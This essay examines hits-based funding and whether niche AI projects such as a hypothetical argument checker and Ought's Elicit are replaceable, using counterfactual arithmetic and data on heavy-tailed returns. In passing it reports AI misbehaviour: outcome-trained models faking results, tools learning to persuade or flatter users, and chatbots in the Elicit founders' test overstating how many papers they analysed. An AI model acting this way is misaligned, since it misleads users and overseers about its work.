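# Hits-based funding as a reply to the replaceability of niche AI projects

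## The objection and the reply in outline

Hits-based funding means paying for many projects that will probably fail, because the funder expects a few large successes to justify the whole portfolio. Venture capitalists fund startups this way, and some philanthropists do the same for scientific research, political advocacy and work on the risks of AI. The approach also offers a reply to an objection about niche AI projects, in which a small team or funder works on a neglected kind of AI tool, method or research without the resources of a leading AI company. Many of these projects aim to steer AI progress, which means changing which technologies arrive, in what order or in what form, more than its overall speed. The objection is that they change nothing, because someone else would soon have done the same work or because far larger forces will decide the outcome anyway. The reply is that most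 of them may change nothing, but a few matter so much that funding a large number is still worthwhile.

### A $200,000 grant

In an invented example, a foundation gives three people $200,000 to spend a year building an AI tool that helps people check arguments. A user pastes in a newspaper column or a policy memo, and the tool picks out the claims, marks the steps that lack support and looks for evidence against them. Real proposals are similar. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists high-quality fact-checking among the applications worth speeding up. The sum is also realistic. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*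 (2026).

Suppose the tool works and 5,000 people use it for three years. The project's gross impact is everything that followed from it, including what would have happened anyway, which here is 15,000 user-years. (Use is a poor measure of good done, but it is easy to count.) Now suppose that a large AI company was going to add much the same feature to its chatbot nine months after the tool came out, and that the same 5,000 people would have switched to it at once. The project's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Here that is nine months of use per person, or 3,750 user-years. The nine months are the project's lead time, which is how much earlier the result arrived because of the project.

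The counterfactual share is counterfactual impact divided by gross impact, which comes to 0.25 for the argument checker. A share of 0 means the project was fully replaceable, and a share of 1 means it was not replaceable at all. Replaceability is the degree to which others would have supplied the same result, and the term began in career advice. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gives an example from Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but someone else would probably have taken the job, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives.

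The share can also be negative. In 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an enthusiastic bystander pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages their spine. The bystander's gross impact is saving a life, but their counterfactual impact is the spinal injury, because the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery.

The grant has a counterfactual of its own, because another foundation might have paid the same three people. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) shows how a funder can estimate this effect. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective programmes in global health, estimates that if it did not pay for a malaria prevention programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, there is a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would. In Togo it puts the chance at 65%. If GiveWell pays instead, those funders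 can spend their money on something else, which GiveWell values at about 14% of the malaria programme. On these figures alone, a GiveWell grant keeps about 83% of its gross impact in Sokoto and about 44% in Togo. This is one important reason why GiveWell rates the programme as around 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto but only around 11 times in Togo. When a reader asked where the 20% and the 65% came from, a staff member answered that they were "necessarily subjective guesses".

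If another foundation had an even chance of funding the argument checker without this grant, and the money the grant freed for that foundation did nothing useful, the grant's counterfactual share is half the project's, or 0.125.

This assumes that the tool works, which the foundation cannot know when it decides. It therefore has to use expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the tool has a 10% chance of reaching its 5,000 users and a 90% chance of reaching nobody, the risk of failure reduces the project's expected gross impact from 15,000 user-years to 1,500. Subtracting what would have happened anyway leaves an expected counterfactual impact of 375 user-years.

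### The objection

Someone who opposes the grant can argue in three steps:

1. Only counterfactual impact counts in a project's favour.
2. Most niche AI projects have little or none, because others would soon have done the same work or because larger forces will swamp whatever the project changed.
3. If most projects of some kind have little or no counterfactual impact, projects of that kind are not worth funding.

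It follows that the foundation should spend its $200,000 on something else.

The first premise has fairly wide support among people who think about giving. 80,000 Hours defends it with the case of a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total donations stay at a roughly constant share of national income, so another charity would most likely have received that money eventually. The fundraiser does good only if the first charity is more cost-effective than the second.

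The second premise covers two cases, and in both the difference the team made is short-lived. A rival may produce the same tool, so the world gets its argument checker anyway. Or nobody may copy the tool, but market forces and better models make it irrelevant within a year. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that such forces "might swamp our investments".

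The third premise is safe to accept for many kinds of project. If nine wells in ten come up dry and the tenth supplies one village, a funder has to pay for ten wells per village, which is probably a bad way to supply water. The inference works here because one successful well is much like another.

### The reply

A defender of the grant can accept the first two premises and reject the third. The defence goes like this:

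1. Only counterfactual impact counts in a project's favour.
2. Most niche AI projects fail, or succeed and change nothing.
3. Counterfactual impact across such projects is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of the projects accounts for a large share of the total.
4. A funder who cannot tell in advance which projects those are should judge the whole portfolio by its expected value.

Funding many projects is worthwhile even if nearly every grant is wasted, provided the few exceptions have a large enough impact. A hit here means a rare project whose counterfactual impact is large enough to make up for many failures. The higher the failure rate, the larger a hit must be. If 99 in 100 grants like the one for the argument checker change nothing, the hundredth has to do as much counterfactual good as $20 million would have done elsewhere.

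A simpler reply disputes the second premise directly. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that half of a big impact is still a lot, and that nobody really knows how much to discount because it is very hard to find out what would have happened otherwise. On that view, a decent share of the typical project's impact may be counterfactual. The hits-based reply does not depend on this, because it relies entirely on the exceptional project.

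### Karnofsky's essay and its successor

The phrase "hits-based giving" comes from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy, which advised the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on their giving. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He also suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, with a small number of enormous successes making up for the rest.

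Karnofsky gave three reasons, the first of which was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with setting off the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields said to have saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was, on one historian's account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States changed the legal profession by spending heavily on long-term legal projects whose success nobody could have predicted. The second reason was comparative advantage. Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can back early and unproven ideas. The third was an analogy with venture capital, where a few investments produce most of the returns.

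The historical reason is the only one of the three that rests on cases. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that it might suffer from survivorship bias, since he did not know how many failures there were for each success. His defence was that the donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists even before they made these gifts. That helps a little, but a small group of philanthropists can still have made a very large number of grants, and the portfolio argument depends on the number of grants.

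Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By its own count, it had by then given over $4 billion on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its current statement of the policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps Karnofsky's example of expected value, which compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The organisation regards the two as equally promising, because 10% of 5,000 is 500.

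The new statement repeats Karnofsky's three reasons but replaces the example of the conservative lawyers with the March of Dimes charity's support for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. It adds a fourth reason, that risky opportunities are "structurally neglected", because an idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal probably has plenty of money already.

Coefficient Giving's tone is more cautious than in 2016. It now expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. Its staff suspect that their models and intuitions err towards optimism more often than pessimism, though uncertainty about an estimate does not always mean that the true value is lower. Failed bets can also have costs. So uncertainty can be a practical reason to prefer the safer grant, even when the riskier one has the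 higher estimated value.

Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, described a similar shift in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He once expected the best grants to be either well-tested or very speculative, but now thinks that high-impact grants can fall anywhere on the risk spectrum. A low chance of success is therefore not in itself a reason to fund the argument checker. The foundation still needs a reason to think that the payoff would be large.

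### Failure is a different charge from replaceability

Karnofsky was answering people who think it irresponsible to make grants that usually fail. The arithmetic of the two $1 million grants is enough to answer them, but it does not settle whether the grants are replaceable. The risky grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected gross impact is 500 deaths averted. If another funder would have prevented 4,500 of those deaths anyway whenever the grant succeeds, its expected counterfactual impact is only 50. If nobody else would have made the safe grant, its counterfactual impact is ten times as large.

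This problem is easy to miss in the analogy with venture capital, because an investor who owns a tenth of a successful company collects a tenth of the proceeds whether or not another investor would have bought the same shares. A philanthropist who wants to improve the world has to subtract what would have happened anyway, and the big numbers in the historical examples, such as the billion people saved from starvation, are gross figures.

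Karnofsky dealt with replaceability when choosing grants. He advised funders to hesitate over anything that looked like a natural fit for another funder, since they might be "moving only a little more quickly" than that funder and so have relatively little impact. This advice helps funders avoid replaceable grants, but it gives no reason to think that a large enough success makes up for replaceability. The fourth reason in the current statement comes closer to answering the objection, since an idea that other donors find too strange is less likely to get their money. But neglect by philanthropists is weak evidence that an AI tool won't be replaced, because the most likely replacement is a company's product.

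The same gap came up when Richard Ngo and Ben Pace publicly debated whether people should go into AI policy. Pace held that most projects do nothing while a few have crucial effects, so small groups should look for high-variance strategies. Ngo, who wrote up the disagreement in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, agreed that success had become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. But he denied that impact had too, arguing that "the distribution of success is often very different from the distribution of impact". Without Facebook, he argued, MySpace would have become the leading social network, and Leibniz could have stood in for Newton. He thought the alternatives would probably have been somewhat worse, but not significantly so.

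If Ngo is right about AI tools, even the most successful projects are replaceable, so the third premise of the reply is false no matter how unevenly success is distributed. There is some reason to fear this for the argument checker, because the more people want such a tool, the more a large company stands to gain by building one. Ngo did not think the pattern held everywhere. He believed that a small group was having a large influence on efforts to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), but admitted that he was not sure how to reconcile this with his general view.

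A commenter on Ngo's write-up suggested a reply to this objection that matters for steering in particular. Two rival web services might each be able to reach a billion users, but with different designs and different consequences, and once a service depends on the audience its early design attracted, it cannot easily change. A replacement may therefore arrive on time and still have worse effects than the project it replaces. Suppose the company's version of the argument checker flatters its users where the small team's version would have corrected them. The counterfactual share of the team's project is then higher than 0.25, provided its design had caught on widely enough for the company to copy it or lose users to it. The commenter could think mostly of trivial examples, such as Google's sparse homepage beside Yahoo's cluttered one, and was unsure how much to believe the idea without better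 ones.

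## How replaceable a niche AI project is

People who object that "someone else would have done it" may mean that another foundation would have paid for the project, that another team would have built it, that somebody else would have had the idea, or that another product would replace the tool. If a large company adds the argument checker's main feature to its chatbot nine months later, it has replaced the tool, though perhaps not the tool's effect on the people who use it. The funder, the team, the idea and the eventual effect can each be replaceable, but one being easy to replace does not imply that another is.

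### Funder, team, idea and effect

Suppose five foundations would pay for an argument checker, but only these three people can build one that works. Each foundation is then almost fully replaceable, and the team is hardly replaceable at all. If one foundation says no, the team gets its $200,000 elsewhere and the tool comes out at much the same time. Now suppose fifty teams could build the tool, but only one foundation thinks it worth paying for. Any one team is replaceable, but the project ends if the foundation refuses, because the other forty-nine teams would have no funder either. Evidence that other teams could do the work therefore doesn't show that any of them would do it.

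Similarly, an idea may be replaceable when its effect isn't, or the other way round. The company might have the same idea but sell the feature only to law firms, in which case the 5,000 users of the free tool would have had nothing without the grant. Or nobody else might ever think of marking the unsupported steps in a newspaper column, but ordinary chatbots might become so good at answering questions about the news that the same people end up equally well informed.

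An engineer deciding whether to join a project needs to know how replaceable its team is, while a foundation deciding whether to fund it needs to know how replaceable its own funding is. Both also need to know how likely the project's effect is to happen anyway, because if it would, even an irreplaceable funder backing an irreplaceable team achieves nothing. The earlier arithmetic for the argument checker combined two kinds of replaceability, since the company could produce the same effect and another foundation could fund the project.

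### A fixed direction or a short lead time

Sceptics about steering also differ in how much they claim. The strong claim is that the direction of technology is fixed, so the same kinds of AI will arrive in the same order whatever a small group does. Its proponents usually cite the long record of people making the same discovery independently. The weak claim is that a small effort gains only a short lead time.

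Neither claim implies the other. An argument checker might be inevitable and still arrive ten years earlier because of one project. Or the project might be only three months ahead, but if schools choose a checker in that time, their choice between two designs could last for decades.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's paper on AI tools and its appendices, accept something close to the weak claim. They find it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades. For the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications, they think a speed-up of only weeks or months may be possible. Where companies have less reason to build an application, or find it harder to envision, they think it may be many months or even years. These ranges are judgements rather than estimates derived from past cases.

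In the Forethought appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede "some degree of technological inevitability" about which approaches to AI win. They do not think it is absolute, because what people build later depends on the foundations they already have. For example, they think agents assembled from language models in readable steps, which people can inspect, look safer than agents trained end to end. Rich companies often develop the dominant approaches, so a small funder could rarely afford to make a rival approach dominant. They suggest that the realistic aim may be to give a promising approach enough money for a serious trial early in its development.

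If the strong claim is true, steering is impossible, though a project can still do good by making a benefit arrive sooner. The weak claim leaves steering possible, but only if the few months come when they can change something.

### What career ethics says about replacements

The most developed thinking about replaceability concerns jobs. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could become a doctor for a charity in the developing world. As with the surgeon, someone else would do most of the same good if she didn't, perhaps saving nine lives a week where she would save ten. Sophie would be much harder to replace if she took a highly paid job and became a donor, because whoever else took that job would probably give away very little.

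MacAskill then estimated how much more good a typical graduate could do by donating than by working for a charity. On figures he called conservative, the graduate could pay for two charity workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. Half of what the graduate would have achieved as a charity worker would have happened anyway, so donating would do 40 times as much good (two times ten, divided by a half). Replaceability contributes only a factor of two, and most of the rest comes from the choice of charity. MacAskill added in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than this, but that the complications did not affect the basic philosophical point.

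In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012) called the comparison between a person and their immediate replacement the Simple Analysis. He objected that the replacement leaves another job open, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. He called this the Iteration Effect and proposed a Sophisticated Analysis that considers every step.

Suppose three equally important AI projects have one vacancy each, and four engineers apply who would do 10, 9, 7 and 4 units of good a year in any of the jobs. If the best engineer withdraws, the other three do 20 units a year between them. If she takes a job, the best three do 26 units, and the weakest engineer does something of no particular value instead. She therefore adds six units a year, compared with one under the Simple Analysis, because her contribution is her own output minus that of the person who drops out at the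 end of the chain.

In 2015, partly because of such ripple effects, 80,000 Hours revised its advice and said it had presented replaceability too simply. It also noted that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the job empty, and that the top candidate may be much better than the next one. The charity admitted that it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend harmful jobs. It apologised, and worried that it had put people off working at high-impact organisations, including its own.

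The revision applies only partly to AI projects. A hospital that needs a surgeon will keep looking until it finds one, but no one is waiting to fill the need for an argument checker, so if the team never starts, perhaps no one will. This makes the project less replaceable than most jobs. But any number of companies can write the same software, whereas only one surgeon can take the post, and one of those companies may already have a billion users. The chain of replacements is also harder to follow. If that company drops its own feature because of the team's tool, its engineers will work on something else, and the foundation can hardly know whether that will be better or worse for the world.

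### Why an acceleration may come to nothing

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply the worry about replaceability to AI tools. They describe several "futility dynamics", processes that shrink the lead a project can gain.

If an application is obviously valuable, investors will have found it and companies may already have built it, so a philanthropist can add little. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that a funder can choose applications that the market rewards poorly. One example might be a tool that tells executives how weak their memos are, since few executives would buy it. But few people may want to use such a tool either, so the foundation might be choosing between a large effect that companies would have produced anyway and a small one that they wouldn't have.

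Companies may also respond to outside money by doing less themselves. In the invented example, the company might see the free argument checker and put off its own feature. If the grant runs out just when the feature was originally due, and the company then needs six months to supply it, users gain nine months of use and lose six. The project's counterfactual impact falls from 3,750 user-years to 1,250. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that a project can use market forces by showing that an application is worth building. A funder who takes this second route wants the project to have imitators, and its impact then depends on how much sooner they start.

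Automation raises a different problem, because work that now takes three people a year may later take an AI system an afternoon. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest concentrating on work that AI will take over more slowly, such as work that needs human input or experiments limited by how fast living things grow. For the argument checker, this would mean paying experienced editors to mark up a few thousand articles and spending less on the interface.

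New technical foundations can make a project irrelevant even if nobody repeats it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of machine translation, where deep learning made earlier tools obsolete. They advise aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, or building things that will stay useful when methods change. A good dataset is more likely to stay useful than scaffolding, the software that developers wrap around a particular model to help it with a task.

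They think a short lead from these measures can be enough if early progress compounds and so lengthens the period in which the tool is ahead, or if the lead comes at a crucial time. For example, a defence might arrive just before a danger instead of just after it. They don't claim that the measures would produce a large and lasting lead.

The crucial-time case suits the hits-based reply well, since a funder who cannot predict the critical months could back many projects and expect most of the leads to be wasted. The case is much less useful for defending any single project. It also needs better evidence than the appendices supply. The only historical example in this part of the argument is machine translation, which is an example of futility. The replies rest on reasoning about how quickly companies adjust. That reasoning is plausible but could easily be wrong by a year in either direction,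 which is about as long as the leads in question.

### When anyone can build the tool

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) takes the point about automation further. It discusses tools for "epistemics", which help people work out what is true. Two years earlier, the main obstacle to such tools was that AI models were not good enough. Forethought now thinks that many useful ones could run on existing models and are missing only because nobody has put in the work. As AI systems take over research and software development, that work will become less of an obstacle, because anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly.

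The scarce things will then be computing power, users' trust, and a way to tell whether a tool's answers are good. A foundation with $200,000 cannot compete with rich companies on computing power, but trust is more promising. People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early tool may keep its users after a better one appears. The same process could lock in a mediocre or manipulative tool. Forethought answers that some tool will get the advantage of being first in any case, so people who worry about this should not leave the field to others.

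Some tools are easier to evaluate than others. A forecast turns out right or wrong, and Forethought thinks investors probably already want forecasting tools, which would make a small team's version fairly replaceable. It is much harder to tell whether a conceptual clarification has clarified anything. A system trained on what users find helpful may learn to persuade them, and they may not notice. Forethought therefore suggests that organisations with good incentives and little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools. This may cost less than building rival tools, and it gives large companies a reason to improve theirs.

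Lukas Finnveden had given similar advice in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He expected much of the work that improves such tools in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years, and offered three guidelines:

- Inform the people who can influence how AI companies and governments use AI to find things out.
- Rely on computation more than on human knowledge. This follows the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods which use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise.
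- Avoid building what others will build better, such as AI agents that can work on long tasks or find their way around ordinary software.

Finnveden liked the idea of AI systems that write large numbers of forecasting questions and later look up the answers, because more computing power makes such a system more useful. He was less keen on tools for narrow, highly structured literature reviews, such as ones that find and combine randomised trials of medical treatments. He thought someone could automate that task perfectly without speeding up strategic thinking very much.

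His second guideline is in tension with Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice to choose work that needs human input. The editors' marked-up articles are hard for an AI system to replicate today, but also the kind of human expertise that more computing power tends to make unnecessary. They are a safer investment if used to test AI systems rather than train them, because someone still has to check whether the next system's judgements are sound.

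Finnveden also described an effect that can last after the tool is replaced. A small organisation might show governments and companies early on how AI can help them make decisions, and so "wake people up" even if a richer rival later drives it out of business. He was only somewhat convinced, because people's expectations may depend far more on how clever the latest chatbot seems than on a demonstration of a specialised tool.

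### What more money does to a small funder

MacAskill's donor was hard to replace because so few people gave money away, but philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also expects new philanthropic money from elsewhere, though it doesn't know how much or when.

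All this should make a small funder more replaceable. If the chance that someone else would pay for the argument checker rises from 50% to 80%, the grant's counterfactual share falls from 0.125 to 0.05.

But a foundation can have plenty of money and still not fund a project, because someone has to read the proposal. Coefficient Giving says that limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from having more impact, and that it will keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones". It has sped up approvals, and 12 days after a first conversation it agreed to an initial grant of $10 million for an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Spending $1 billion in grants of $200,000 would still take 5,000 grants. It has moved towards larger sums instead, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $68 million over three years for Epoch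 AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

A small funder who sends another $200,000 to Epoch AI is probably very replaceable, since a much richer funder that knows the organisation well is already paying for it. A small funder who finds three unknown people with an odd idea may be much less replaceable, because the time spent finding them and judging whether they could do it is hard to replace.

Staff shortages also affect the value of the money that a small grant frees for another funder. GiveWell could assume that a malaria funder would spend the freed money on something else of some value. But if Coefficient Giving is short of staff rather than money, an extra $200,000 is worth little to it, and the staff time it saves by not investigating the argument checker may be worth more.

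Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If the argument checker hires three engineers who would otherwise have joined another safety project, the foundation has to subtract the work they would have done there from the argument checker's impact, and Todd's chain of replacements begins. Because people are scarcer than money, this deduction could be larger than the one for the chance that another funder would have paid.

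### Ought and Elicit

Ought, a non-profit machine learning lab, illustrates these distinctions. Its research assistant, Elicit, began as a niche project, and large companies later released products that do much of the same work. In April 2022, when Ought (2022) described how Elicit worked, the lab had a team of eight and was funded by grants from Open Philanthropy, the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and others.

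Besides helping people find papers, it was meant to push AI towards process-based systems while the choice was still open. In a post on the EA Forum, the team explained that these systems work in small steps people can understand and check. In an outcome-based system, by contrast, developers reward a model for good final results, which it may learn to fake. Ought began with literature reviews because there was already a rich discipline of combining research findings, and because researchers wanted help with reviews most (Ought, 2022).

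By at least one funder's account, Ought's funders were partly replaceable from early on. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, which includes $50,000 for Ought, repeats the fund's earlier view that hiring limited the lab more than money did. The fund gave anyway, partly because nearly all of Ought's money came from two sources, and partly to show what sort of organisation the fund was likely to support. In 2023 Elicit became a separate company and bought Ought's intellectual property (Ought 2023). An independent board that included Cotton-Barratt decided on the sale. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit had by then raised $9 million in seed funding. So investors were ready to take over from philanthropists once the product was popular, but this is weak evidence that they would have paid for the earlier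 research.

The team was early with its idea. In an essay written for the OECD in early 2022, Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who later co-founded the company Elicit, described a tool that found papers relevant to a research question, summarised each abstract's answer to it, and extracted details such as the population studied. They wrote that the tool was then the only research assistant using large pretrained language models such as GPT-3.

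Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, provides some independent support for this. In *The bleeding edge* (2022), he called Elicit one of the first tools in the world to use OpenAI's new service for adapting GPT-3 to particular tasks. He had tried many academic search engines that answer questions, and Elicit was the first to strike him as potentially useful. But when he asked it for the gender of the participants in five studies, it extracted only three correctly.

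Elicit grew quickly from a small base. It had about 1,500 monthly users according to the team's April 2022 post, and about 10,000 in August 2022, when Ought answered questions from the public. By the time of its seed funding in 2023, by its own count, over 200,000 researchers used Elicit each month.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) shows that large companies had a comparable product by February 2025 at the latest, almost three years after Ought described a working literature-review tool. Elicit's lead may have been shorter than that, because a startup might have built something similar in 2022 or 2023 if Ought had not. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to all developers in late 2021, and over 300 applications used it by early 2022. But if Elicit's success encouraged others to build such tools, its lead was longer than the dates suggest. Ought itself said in 2022 that people looking for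 one-sided evidence would probably find Elicit no more useful in the long run than other search tools that combine language models with retrieval.

By 2026 the founders were describing a narrower difference. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a podcast interview, Byun said that for quick, lightweight questions Elicit was almost just "getting to parity". She claimed the difference was trust at scale. Elicit's models write a plan in a small programming language that the company designed, and the software carries out every step, so the 9,999th document goes through the same process as the fifth. Stuhlmüller described an informal test in which the team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked how many they had really analysed, he said, the models replied that they had not done all 100.

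This is the founders' own account of their product, and one anecdotal test is weak evidence. They do have some demanding customers, including seven of the top 20 life sciences companies by the podcast's count. But to keep this position, Elicit had to rebuild its product around AI agents from the spring of 2025, the sort of change in foundations that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warned about. Stuhlmüller also thought that Anthropic had recently launched a feature with similar properties. When the interviewer asked whether new models would absorb Elicit's scaffolding, he said he expected some questions to stay tricky for the models for a while, but that this was hard to predict.

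Ought's larger aim had fared worse. In 2022 it hoped that Elicit would be an "existence proof" of a better way to do complex tasks, which others would adopt out of self-interest. Four years later Stuhlmüller described the leading models as trained on outcomes, and guessed that the companies did little to evaluate the process by which their models reach an answer. Literature search, which companies also had good reason to build, had spread. Nobody else had produced the effect that Ought most wanted, so that effect was not replaceable in the same way, but Ought had not produced it either.

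In an October 2025 talk, written up as Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, Stuhlmüller asked whether better tools for human reasoning would "all just happen automatically as a result of AI progress". He said he didn't want to work on the vision behind them if it was wrong. He invited the audience to help build the tools, but thought that getting people to adopt them might matter most.

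## Whether influence on technology is heavy-tailed

If most projects leave the direction of AI unchanged, as Ought did, the hits-based reply depends on a few projects changing it greatly, in ways that would not have happened without them. Economists have found heavy tails among startups, patents and aid projects, but they measured money, users and citations rather than this kind of influence.

### What makes a tail heavy

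People's heights roughly follow a bell curve. If the average adult is 170 cm tall and the standard deviation is 10 cm, the tallest 1% of people account for about 1.2% of everyone's combined height, and nobody is twice as tall as the average. The impact of projects might be distributed very differently, with one project mattering more than the next hundred combined.

The distribution of a project's impact X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x), the probability that the impact exceeds x, shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that e^(λx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive λ. In a bell curve, this probability shrinks faster than exponentially. People also use "heavy-tailed" loosely to mean that a few cases account for a large share of the total. This is usually true of distributions that meet the exact definition, but it also depends on the rest of the distribution.

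The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

for any x above the smallest possible value, m. The number α is the tail index. If α is 1, projects with at least twice a given impact are half as common, and if α is 2 they are a quarter as common. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail.

When α is above 1, a short calculation gives the share of the total that the top fraction q of projects holds. A project is in this group if its impact is at least m · q^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution, the average impact of the projects above any threshold is the threshold times α/(α − 1), so the group's average is q^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying this by q, the group's share of the projects, gives its share of the impact:

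q^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 1.1, the top 1% of projects hold about 66% of the total impact, and a funder who missed all of them would lose that share. With α = 2, the share is only 10%, although that distribution is also heavy-tailed. If α is 1 or less, the formula no longer applies because the distribution has no finite average. The average of a real sample then does not converge as the sample grows, because a new largest case eventually pushes it up again.

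A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of impact follows a bell curve, can look much like a Pareto distribution. It tends to arise when an outcome is the product of many independent factors, such as how well a tool works, how many people try it and how long they keep using it. It also meets the exact definition of heavy-tailed, but large enough values are rarer than in any Pareto distribution.

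In both the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a lognormal distribution chosen to match it at this point, the top 10% of projects hold 81% of the total. The top 1% hold 66% under the Pareto distribution but 44% under the lognormal, and the top 0.1% hold 53% and 18% respectively. The two differ mostly in cases so rare that a small sample seldom contains them. A random sample of 40 projects has only a 33% chance of including even one from the top 1%. The difference matters to a funder because, with a Pareto tail, much of the expected value lies in successes larger than any the funder has seen.

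### Startups, patents and drugs

*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) makes the broadest comparison, using data on patents, startups and new drugs. It estimates α from roughly the most valuable quarter of cases in each dataset.

| What they measured | Cases | Share of value held by the top 10% | α in the upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
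| Value of German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Value of US inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Royalties on Harvard patents | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Royalties on patents of six US universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Venture investments, first sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Venture investments, second sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Share values of technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
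| Profits on drugs launched in the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| Profits on drugs launched in 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

In every data set, a small group of cases took a large share of the returns, and α was above 1 only for the drugs. If the returns followed a Pareto distribution, the lower values would mean that even a very large portfolio has no stable average return. But a lognormal distribution fitted most of the data best. When Scherer and colleagues plotted the individual cases on logarithmic scales, the points formed a curve instead of the straight line of a Pareto distribution, though the upper end was often nearly straight.

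In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen applied statistical methods designed for rare, extreme cases to patent owners' valuations of their patents and to counts of how often later patents cite an earlier one. They concluded that the upper tail of the distribution is heavier than a lognormal's.

How heavy the tail looks also depends on how researchers value a patent. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* summarises 1986 estimates by the economist Ariel Pakes, in which the top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany, far below the 88% in the table. The German sample in the table also includes only patents whose owners kept paying fees for the full term, from 1977 to 1995, so it leaves out every patent that an owner had given up as worthless.

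A heavy-tailed portfolio isn't necessarily a good investment. Scherer and colleagues calculated the returns by the end of 1995 from investing $1,000 in each of 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. The Adobe shares alone would have been worth $77,565. The whole portfolio would have been worth $534,580, only about 7% more than the same money invested in the Nasdaq index, and the difference was not statistically significant. The initial search had missed one company, Microsoft, where $1,000 would have grown to $129,958. Including it raises the portfolio's lead over the index to about 31%.

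AI projects could be just as unequal in their influence and still do less good, on average, than other uses of the money. A funder who happens to miss one project may also reach the wrong conclusion about the whole field.

A high failure rate does not create a heavy tail either. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied 16 large companies and found that 57% of research projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those made an adequate return, so only 27% succeeded at all three stages. Scherer and colleagues later simulated 156 firms with similar success probabilities and the same potential profit for each. The top tenth earned just 24% of the profits. The simulated results resembled the real distributions only when the potential profits were very unequal. If nine in ten AI tools fail and the tenth is always of modest use, there are no very large successes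 for a hits-based funder to find.

Some of the rewards in software do seem to be very unequal. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, a study circulated by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares two ways firms used the web and mobile phones. Firms that improved an existing business, such as a local radio station or newspaper, gained roughly in proportion to its size. Firms that invented something new rarely succeeded, but their successes produced the largest value. AI tools also apply a general technology, so these cases are closer to the argument checker than a drug is, but the study still measures commercial success.

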